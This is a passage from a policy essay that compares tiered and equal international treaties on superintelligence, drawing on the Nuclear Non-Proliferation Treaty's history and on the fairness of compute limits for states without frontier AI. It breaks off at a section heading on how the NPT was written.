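Anyone who supports a ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence has little reason to prefer a jointly owned one. Forethought's project would eventually build superintelligence. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead of competitors that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought admits that this would speed up AI development but thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it. It might be hard to stop a project that had spent a trillion dollars to get ahead, especially if its shareholders were waiting for profits.

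The consortium is closer to a ban, although Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Their laboratory could not move to more capable systems until it had shown that its current ones were safe, so if it never showed this, the consortium would never build a superintelligence. Its members would still need to resist lowering the standard of proof after years of expensive work without a result.

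The best argument for having a laboratory at all, made in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is that inspectors who do no research will eventually fail to recognise a new danger. This applies strongly to AI, because algorithms keep improving. But inspectors could study algorithms, test existing models and look for ways to control them without training anything more powerful. An equal ban such as the MIRI draft could include a laboratory limited to this work, and require a much larger majority, or a new treaty, before the laboratory could do more.

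## Has inequality weakened the nuclear treaty?

The NPT has divided states into tiers since it entered into force in 1970, so there is more than half a century of evidence on how governments react to unequal treatment. Many have resented it from the start. It is harder to tell whether resentment has changed their behavior, for instance by leading them to stay out of the treaty, cheat or leave.

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland and other countries had asked for one since the 1950s, but the two superpowers began drafting only in the mid-1960s, after weighing the risks of widespread proliferation for themselves (Gibbons 2021). In November 1965 the UN General Assembly set five principles for the negotiators. One was that the treaty should contain an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers,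 and India judged every later draft by that principle.

### India's objection

In March 1967 the Indian government told its parliament that the treaty should not be "discriminatory" or "unequal" (Parliament of India, 1967). That September its negotiator in Geneva, V.C. Trivedi, objected that non-nuclear states would accept a legal prohibition while the nuclear powers would only express good intentions about disarmament. He saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", and said the draft also gave a few states a "tacit licence" to enlarge their arsenals (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967).

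Trivedi then argued that existing arsenals threatened countries without nuclear weapons, so a treaty that let those arsenals grow would make these countries less safe. Supporters of the draft replied that limits were unrealistic because the nuclear powers would never accept them. Trivedi answered that it was just as unrealistic to expect other countries to be enthusiastic about a discriminatory treaty. He also complained of a "double veto" on amendments and pointed out that Article I would let one nuclear power help another make weapons. Both features are still in the treaty.

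When the General Assembly approved the text on 12 June 1968, 95 states voted for it and four against. India was one of 21 that abstained.

Indian government files suggest that a fairer draft would not have changed India's decision not to sign. IDSA's *NPT@50* studies these files and finds that the government had decided to refuse before the superpowers presented their joint draft in the spring of 1968. M.A. Husain, one of India's negotiators, advised against proposing amendments because, if the others accepted them, India might have to sign. He also wanted to avoid stressing the threat from China, which had attacked India in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. The nuclear powers might respond by offering to protect India, which would weaken its reason for staying out. A committee of senior officials recommended voting for any stronger disarmament clause and then explaining that it did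 not go far enough.

IDSA concludes that idealistic language served as a cover for national interest, which is largely right about the tactics but may underrate the grievance. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a secret note to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, her secretary Haksar (1968) repeated the complaint that the treaty would subject only non-nuclear states to inspection. He compared it with the Japanese peace treaty, which India had refused to sign as unequal. He was not writing for a foreign audience, so Indian leaders probably did think the treaty unjust as well as inconvenient.

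India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the later tests. The NPT was originally due to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which Singh argues made the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers permanent and legitimate. In his view, India could have kept an undeclared ability to build weapons as long as the world had not formally accepted any other country's arsenal, but after 1995 it had to choose between "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament" and equal security for all. He calls the existing arrangement, with different standards of security for different countries, "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

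Singh also describes an inequality that the treaty does not mention. Most countries without nuclear weapons were protected by a country that had them. By Singh's count, only Africa and southern Asia lacked this protection, and India had two nuclear-armed neighbours.

This is the most direct claim by a senior official that the treaty's inequality led a country to arm itself. But Singh was defending a decision already made, and his essay gives at least as much space to China and its nuclear help for Pakistan. India had also tested its first device when the treaty still had an end date. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the 1998 tests to a consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. It says another government might well have tested sooner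 or later.

The desire for recognition matters for any tiered treaty. If nuclear weapons set the five great powers apart, building them is one way to claim the same rank. A treaty that reserved superintelligence for the United States and China could make the technology more attractive to governments that felt they deserved the same status.

India has, by contrast, joined weapons bans that apply the same rules to every state. Singh notes that it was an original party to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which he presents as consistent with its commitment to non-discriminatory disarmament. India later destroyed its chemical stockpile. This suggests that equal rules made a ban easier for India to accept, though chemical weapons were also worth much less to it than nuclear ones.

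### How the complaint led to a second treaty

Few other states refused to join, but many shared India's complaint. Argentina's representatives called the NPT a treaty for "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Many non-nuclear states that did join considered it unfair and thought it offered them too little security. They were patient mainly because the nuclear-weapon states had promised in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

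Renewal gave the states without nuclear weapons one strong means of pressing for disarmament. After 25 years the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time, so these states could have made each renewal depend on progress. In 1995 they gave up this leverage and agreed, without a vote, to extend the treaty indefinitely. In return they got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension is good evidence that most members wanted the treaty to survive, but it also left members unhappy with the five nuclear-weapon states with little to bargain with, short of leaving.

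Over the next two decades, some of these governments changed their approach. At the 2010 review conference, the members recorded their deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. In March 2013, Norway held a conference in Oslo on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether emergency services could cope. Mexico and Austria each hosted another in 2014. All five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from Oslo, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, attended the last meeting, in Vienna.

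The conferences gave countries without nuclear weapons a stronger claim to a say in disarmament. Under Article VI, these countries can do little more than ask the five nuclear powers to keep their promise to negotiate disarmament. But fallout and famine would cross borders, so Costa Rica has as much at stake in a nuclear war as France. Its government could also help to write a ban without waiting for the nuclear powers. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear ones. In Vienna, Austria pledged to work towards filling this gap in the law, and more than 100 states later joined the pledge.

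In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the text of the resulting treaty, the TPNW. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the talks, voted against it.

The TPNW is the largest visible result of resentment at the NPT's two classes of members. Its supporters stayed in the NPT, which the TPNW's preamble calls a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. About two in five of the NPT's non-nuclear members have joined the TPNW. They promised again not to have nuclear weapons, this time on equal terms, and so reinforced the duty they had been complaining about. At the TPNW's first review conference, governments were still looking for ways to verify disarmament and to help communities harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons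 ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

### Three failed review conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The last three conferences failed to reach agreement, which had never happened three times in a row (Elbahtimy 2026, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

| Conference | What prevented agreement | Who objected |
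|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine | Russia |
| 2026 | A sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons | Iran, while the United States insisted on keeping it |

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

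People disagree about how far the treaty's inequality was to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that the Iran conflict was the main cause, but also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for getting the most important disarmament language removed from the draft.

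The changes to the text support Chatham House's complaint. The nuclear-weapon states would not accept a call to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final version asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft also stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final text omitted this principle, which would have answered Singh's accusation about 1995.

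Even so, the weak disarmament language does not seem to have caused the deadlock. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), which campaigns for disarmament, complained afterwards that many non-nuclear states had been flexible while the nuclear-weapon states had not. Without the dispute over Iran, the non-nuclear states might well have accepted a document that asked less of the nuclear-weapon states than earlier ones had. They would have gained one modest concession, a structured discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports at the next conference. The United States tried to save the section on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

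Most members consider the treaty unfair, yet a nuclear-weapon state prevented agreement in both 2015 and 2022, and one was a party to the dispute in 2026. Ireland and Russia have the same power to block a document under the consensus rule, but Ireland has more reason to want an agreed document, since it has no other way to hold the five nuclear-weapon states to their promises.

The failures have not suspended any country's obligations, and inspections don't depend on a final document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the legal commitments remained. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs.

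### Does membership keep states from seeking the bomb?

People have predicted the NPT's collapse since the 1960s, and the European Leadership Network, a think tank, points out that they have been wrong each time. Several governments were intensely hostile to the treaty at first. West Germany had prominent opponents of it in government but ratified it in 1975. Argentina joined in 1995, 27 years after the treaty opened for signature. Nearly every state now belongs, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

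Membership figures can overstate a treaty's influence, though, because governments that don't want nuclear weapons give up nothing by joining. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states don't want the bomb and the other 20 are tempted. Half of the tempted states will start a weapons programme whether or not they join a treaty. If 78 of the uninterested states and 10 of the tempted ones join, the 88 members will have 5 programmes among them, or about 6%. The 12 outsiders will also have 5, or about 42%. Members would then seem about one-seventh as likely to pursue the bomb, even though the treaty had no effect.

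To avoid this mistake, researchers need to compare members and non-members that were equally tempted. They can measure some sources of temptation, such as military disputes and long-standing rivalries, but not a leader's private intentions. Nearly every state has joined, so they also have few non-members to study. These difficulties may explain why the statistical results disagree. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarized 13 quantitative studies, which found a variety of effects, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS on whether statistics can settle the question.

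There are still good reasons to think that membership restrains some governments. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two, drawn from a 2016 article by Fuhrmann and Lupu. First, the treaty makes it easier for states to learn what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier. Second, domestic politics can help keep a government to its commitment. For example, ratification gives opponents of a weapons programme a legal argument against it. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

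But none of these studies can show whether an equal treaty would have done better, because the same states have never joined a nuclear treaty on equal terms. The studies test whether membership matters, and an unfair treaty could still restrain its members. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups scholars' explanations for joining into five kinds: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. Belief that the rules are legitimate falls mainly under global norms, so a government that thinks the NPT is illegitimate may still have the other four kinds of reasons to stay.

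### Resentment without defection

The states that complain most about the NPT's two classes have mostly kept to its rules. The six members of the New Agenda Coalition are all still in the treaty, and none has nuclear weapons. One of them, South Africa, had built a few but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. India never joined the treaty, so it did not defect from it.

The treaty's record is worse than a count of withdrawals would suggest. Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Leaders in Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have also threatened to leave the treaty or seek nuclear weapons (American Bar Association's *Nuclear non proliferation if you can keep it*). But when North Korea withdrew in 2003, it mainly blamed threats from the United States, not the treaty's two classes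 of members. Security fears and the ambitions of particular rulers seem to explain these cases better than unfairness does.

Iran's case may prove more damaging because it involves a privileged state's treatment of one in the lower tier. Iran had to accept inspections that the United States could refuse, and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. American officials reply that Iran had denied inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use. Whoever is right, other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors makes a country less safe.

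Resentment has had a clearer effect on attempts to make the rules stricter. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives them wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. Brazil considered the regime one-sided. It kept its existing promises, but its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

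The NPT could survive this kind of refusal because its central rule has hardly needed to change since 1968, but the compute limits in an AI treaty would have to keep falling. If non-frontier states followed Brazil's example and refused lower limits, they could remain members in good standing while the existing limits became too high to prevent anything dangerous. To avoid this, drafters could let an agency lower the limits without each state's consent, but lower-tier states that already felt excluded would probably resist giving it that power.

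### Why living without AI could be harder than living without the bomb

Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons very much. The weapons can't run hospitals, teach children or make factories more productive, so a country that gives them up loses no civilian benefit. Advanced AI could do all of these things, and countries without it would lose more as the leading countries' models improved. How much they would lose depends on where the treaty draws its line. If countries in the lower tier gave up only superintelligence and had secure access to everything below it, most would be renouncing something they could not afford to build anyway. If they were held to models several years behind the frontier, their companies and voters would notice the gap every year.

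Many of the NPT's non-nuclear members also had a nuclear-armed ally. West Germany and Japan could do without their own weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and it could use that promise to press them to join the treaty. Such promises were never equally good for every country. An American Bar Association article notes that Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and that Libya's government was overthrown after the country had given up its weapons programme. In 1967 India sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and London to ask about guarantees, but the nuclear powers preferred to offer them only to countries that signed the treaty.

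No country has offered others a comparable guarantee against superintelligence, and it is unclear what one would contain. A nuclear ally can threaten to retaliate after an attack, but that threat would not help a country whose industries had lost their markets to foreign AI. An ally could also do nothing against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, since the ally would be in the same danger. The frontier states could still pressure other governments by withholding advanced chips, at least until those governments found another supplier.

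The NPT also gave its members some protection from each other. Argentina and Brazil had been rivals for decades, and each was safer if the other could not build a bomb. For many countries, a new arsenal next door was a more immediate worry than the five that already existed. India was an exception because its most powerful neighbour already had one of the five, and India never joined the treaty. A tiered AI treaty could put many more states in India's position, because the countries most likely to build a superintelligence would be the ones allowed to continue. Brazil would gain little safety from Argentina's promise not to build one.

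The nuclear powers also had more time to win over doubters than supporters of an AI treaty may have. China and France took 24 years to join the NPT, but the treaty worked tolerably well without them because both already had weapons and neither could end the agreement by building more. If a capable state took that long to accept an AI treaty, it might build a superintelligence long before it joined.

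## Is an equal ban fair to states without frontier AI?

An equal ban on superintelligence would avoid the unequal rules that critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complain about. But a government without frontier AI could still object that it was accepting the same limit as the United States and China while starting far behind them.

Formal fairness means applying the same rule to everyone. Substantive fairness also depends on what each party can still do under the rule, what it gives up and what it gets. The French novelist Anatole France mocked purely formal fairness in 1894 by praising the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A ban on superintelligence would instead constrain the richest states, since only they could break it. But a treaty would have to enforce the ban with limits on chips and training, and those limits would bind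 many more countries.

### How the limits would freeze a lead

The MIRI draft would let models already above its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP stay in use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A state without such a model could use at most about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, or a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B, so it could not match either model with the same methods.

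Many governments could afford to attempt a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost around $7 million, before staff, data and failed attempts. The treaty would therefore deny these governments something within their means, which a ban on superintelligence alone would not.

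Better methods would make up some of the difference. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a team would need methods about 15 months newer than DeepSeek's to match R1 within the ceiling. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so this may already be possible. But the leading companies also have better methods, and far more chips. If one of them had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty took effect, a newcomer would be limited to a hundredth of that. Closing the gap would take more than four years of progress in algorithms, and the draft would ban most of the research that produces such progress.

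### What open weights change

DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of these two models, so a state that could not train models as capable could download them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 670 gigabytes. The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry could run the model on it. Scher and colleagues say that between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling in mid-2025. They think it is infeasible to stop people from using the ones with published weights.

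The lead that matters is therefore in companies' private models. The draft would not oblige the owners to share them. Even when the treaty's inspectorate tested a newly trained model, other parties would get access only if the owner agreed.

Kazakhstan's experience shows why having a model's weights is worth more than having a subscription. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the country's two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on weights published by Meta. Its first national supercomputer started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The US government could delay the chips, but it could not take back a model that Kazakh engineers had already downloaded.

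The draft would still cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. The larger Kazakh model starts from a Meta model with 70 billion weights. At six operations per weight for each token, the cap would allow further training on about 240 billion tokens. The developers could use up to 24 billion tokens without asking anyone, but would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to use more. Kazakhstan could probably still build a good Kazakh model, but an ambitious version would depend on two foreign governments.

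allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a brief from a UN-backed scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Under a cap, English speakers would keep models that already work well for them, while speakers of Barbadian creole would depend on whatever improvements the cap allowed.

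Open weights would only partly offset the lead that a ban preserves for states with frontier AI. Once the treaty took effect, nobody could train new models above the ceiling, so the only newer models left to publish would be those companies already held in private. Publishing them would make the ban fairer, but it would also let anyone with enough chips remove their safeguards, and no government could recall the models. Negotiators worried about misuse would have good reason to oppose publication.

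### Why non-frontier states could call it unfair

Even if a country can download free models, it might remain a customer of the companies that own the best ones. The Pakistani essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that no country should "remain only a consumer" of AI.

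Kazakhstan has a lot at stake. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and RUSI reports that the government hopes AI will become an export industry. The country is building a data-centre complex that is supposed to hold 100,000 processors, with $10 billion of planned investment. Under the MIRI draft, the site could run existing models and sell computing power for permitted uses, but it could not train a large general-purpose model. Kazakhstan would therefore be investing in an industry whose most valuable products had to come from abroad.

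Some of the draft's inspection rules would also be harder on countries with few chips. Every party would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s, such as Google's largest, could generally stay where they are once inspectors had fitted monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared sites, though their owners could keep using them remotely. A university in Nairobi with 50 chips might therefore have to send them away. Kenya also has far fewer officials than the United States who could carry out these rules.

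Military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections, with less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that this might damage the agreement if other parties saw it as unfair. They probably would, since the United States and China have more of these sites than other countries.

The moral complaint is that non-frontier states would bear these costs although they did nothing to create the danger. Environmental treaties have dealt with similar complaints. The 1992 UN climate convention expects more of rich countries, partly because they produced most of the past emissions. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply. A superintelligence treaty could adopt the principle that those who caused the problem should pay more, but it could not safely give developing countries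 extra years, because a dangerous training run in a poor country would be as bad as one in California.

### Why it could still be the fairer arrangement

Without a treaty, non-frontier states share fully in the risk of catastrophe but have almost no say in whether companies take it. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise earns $1 trillion. One state hosts the developers and gets $500 billion, while another with the same population gets $10 billion. Both face the same chance of extinction, but the host stands to gain fifty times as much. If the two value their survival equally, the highest odds of catastrophe the second state should accept are one-fiftieth of those the host should accept.

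Those invented numbers include only profits. A superintelligence that people could control might also produce cheap medicines and better crops, which would benefit countries that owned no shares in it. If such benefits raised the second state's gain to $200 billion, the host's reward would be only two and a half times as large. A poor country with high child mortality might gain more from the medicines and crops than a rich one. The argument from unequal rewards is therefore strongest if the profits stay with a few companies, or if nobody can control the system.

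The states closest to building superintelligence would also give up the most under a ban. Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. American investors have paid for data centres expecting ever more capable models, and Barbados has no comparable investment to lose. The United States would still have the best models when the treaty took effect, but it could no longer extend its lead.

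Whether freezing the lead hurts the countries behind depends on what would have happened without a treaty. The computation used for the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Scher and colleagues cite. A country that cannot increase its spending at that rate falls further behind, so a freeze would stop the gap from widening. But DeepSeek came close to the frontier with much less computation than its American rivals, and France or India might hope to do the same. A freeze would take away their real chance of catching up. Most poorer countries would lose a much smaller chance, and would be spared the same danger as everyone else.

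The fairness argument is much stronger for the ban on superintelligence than for the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the leaders give up the most under the ban. The ceiling stops newcomers from training models that the leaders already have, and only safety justifies this. If negotiators could safely raise the ceiling to 10^25, more countries could build their own models and the complaint of unfairness would be much weaker. But setting it too high could harm those countries too.

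### What these states have asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, is the clearest joint request. The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Tokayev. The United States and China are not among the 20. More than half of the countries are European, so the list is only limited evidence of what the Global South wants.

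The Call proposes that companies test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call does not propose a ban or tiers.

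That last phrase does not specify what the states would do once they met. They could agree to stop every developer, or the frontier states could explain why they intended to carry on. The Call would be compatible with either kind of treaty, but it does contain a standard of fairness. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and they want countries in every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. An equal ban that left most governments unable to assess a model would not meet that standard.

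Two months later, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's call to action included a request that governments and businesses invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Finland's transport and communications ministry linked the meeting to the September Call and wanted more attention to sharing AI's benefits evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

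Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, demanded both protection and access. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She argued that a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). When an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.

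The MIRI draft also contains a kind of kill switch, but Barbados would not control it. Inspectors might use chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Mottley wants Barbados to be able to protect itself from foreign AI, but the draft could let Washington and Beijing switch off computers there.

Many governments may not have decided what they think of a ban, so it would be a mistake to read their silence as support or opposition. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But allAfrica reported that, according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never before taken part in any discussion on the subject.

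African leaders have been seeking a greater say in AI rules, according to Kihaki's report from Kenya, *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*. Eight days before Finland published the Call, The Express Tribune's *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026) reported that Ramaphosa wanted an independent body to oversee AI within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. Kazakhstan's president, Tokayev, has asked for inclusive global governance while offering his country as a regional digital hub (Kemelova, *Tokayev Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*, 2026). Both presidents signed the Call while pursuing their own plans.

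India, Brazil and the African Union were not among the Call's first signatories, and their earlier statements focus more on access than on restraint. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. That July, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's presidency called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for developing countries to have access to the technology. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy includes reducing risks among its priorities, alongside building capabilities and attracting investment.

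All three statements came before the October 2025 campaign to prohibit superintelligence, so none of them is for or against a ban. They do suggest that it would be hard to persuade states to accept a treaty that offers only restrictions. India also refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, so equal rules would probably be necessary to get India's agreement, but they might not be enough.

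### Which remedies could a tiered treaty offer too?

Negotiators could answer much of the fairness complaint by adding benefits to an equal ban. A tiered treaty could offer most of the same benefits, though some would be worth less.

| Remedy | What the MIRI draft contains | What a tiered treaty could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to permitted AI | A presumption in favour of chip sales to parties; no right to another party's models | Access to the leaders' models, though probably not to their latest ones |
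| Shared computing power | Pooled resources and research infrastructure, as part of a possible path to the treaty | The same, within the lower tier's training limit |
| Seats on the governing council | Two seats at first, with others possible later | Seats, but with little power over the upper tier |
| Funding for compliance | Council members pay the treaty's own budget | The same, and perhaps more |

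Guaranteed access would be worth more under an equal ban, because the best permitted models would change slowly. If the treaty gave all parties secure use of the strongest existing model, all parties could remain roughly equal for years. In a tiered treaty, the leaders would keep training new models, so a model they shared might be out of date within months. Lower-tier countries would need a promise of access to each new version, and the leaders could delay that access whenever they wanted an advantage.

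Another reason an equal ban would need a firm guarantee is that a treaty run jointly by Washington and Beijing could stop countries from turning to one when the other refuses to sell. Kazakhstan now has that option, having joined both the American-led Pax Silica initiative, on AI and supply chains, and China's new AI cooperation organisation. RUSI notes that it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to have joined both. The draft's presumption in favour of chip sales offers some protection, but chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, so a country could buy processors and still struggle to build its own industry.

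Negotiators could also let a group of states without a large model train one together above the normal ceiling. The draft already allows larger supervised runs for activities that its inspectorate considers safe, such as medical technology, but a shared general-purpose model would require a much broader exception. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP using today's methods would also produce a model more capable than gpt-oss-120B, so the fairest remedy for the frozen lead would weaken the limit meant to keep everyone safe.

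Shared computing power would conflict less with the treaty's purpose. Xinhua reported that the Bridgetown participants proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. At 2025 prices, the chips alone for a pool of 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million. Inspectors could monitor one large site more easily than hundreds of small ones, and the Nairobi university could send its 50 chips to a pool that Kenya partly controlled. A tiered treaty could pay for the same pools, but upper-tier states might want to keep them small, because 10,000 chips would also let lower-tier states break their training limit quickly.

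Non-frontier states are harder to offer a council seat in a tiered treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could invite other parties to join its discussions, and all parties could recommend amendments at a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Negotiators could give non-frontier states more say by reserving a Council seat for each region and requiring a large majority of all parties to approve lifting the ban, which is the decision that affects those states most.

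A tiered treaty could give seats to states without frontier AI and let them vote on inspections, benefits and their own limits. But if they could also vote to stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, the frontier states would lose the freedom that put them in a higher tier. Without that power, the lower-tier states would be in much the same position as the non-nuclear states in the NPT.

Funding is the one remedy that a tiered treaty might provide more generously. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Council members would pay for the inspectorate, so the United States and China would at first cover its entire cost. Each country would still need its own regulators and a way to find its chips, and the draft has no fund for this. The Montreal Protocol's parties set up such a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals. Guterres has proposed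 a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could give similar help under either kind of treaty. Under a tiered treaty, frontier states that kept developing AI would have larger profits to pay into it, but the countries receiving the money would still be exposed to whatever those states built.

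## Why would leading AI states prefer a tiered treaty, and when would they accept an equal ban?

Non-frontier states can ask for council seats, funding and access to models, but no treaty will do much unless the frontier states sign it. Frontier states have the most to give up under an equal ban, and they would give up much less under a tiered treaty, which would let them keep developing AI while holding back their competitors.

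### What a leader would keep

A tiered treaty written by the United States alone would stop other countries from training frontier models while American companies continued, so the American lead would grow. Under an equal ban, the lead would stop growing when the ban took effect, and other countries could then catch up until they reached its limit.

A lead in AI has military uses. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping accepted one equal rule, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI's security risks. McGuire thinks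 nuclear weapons are probably the only military area in which the two governments would give up the advantages of AI.

The leading companies want to keep the lead too. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task now is not to squander their advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But according to a critical reply, Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. An equal ban would meet the wish for caution, but only a tiered treaty would also protect the lead.

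Revenue is another reason to prefer a tiered treaty. Mahmood reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to a leaked filing, and that other frontier companies are in the same position. These companies expect to recover their spending by selling better models. An equal ban would block many of those future products, whereas a tiered treaty would allow them and remove some competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the contest with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of the advice Washington gets about the US lead in AI therefore comes from firms that profit from that lead.

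### How two rivals wrote the NPT

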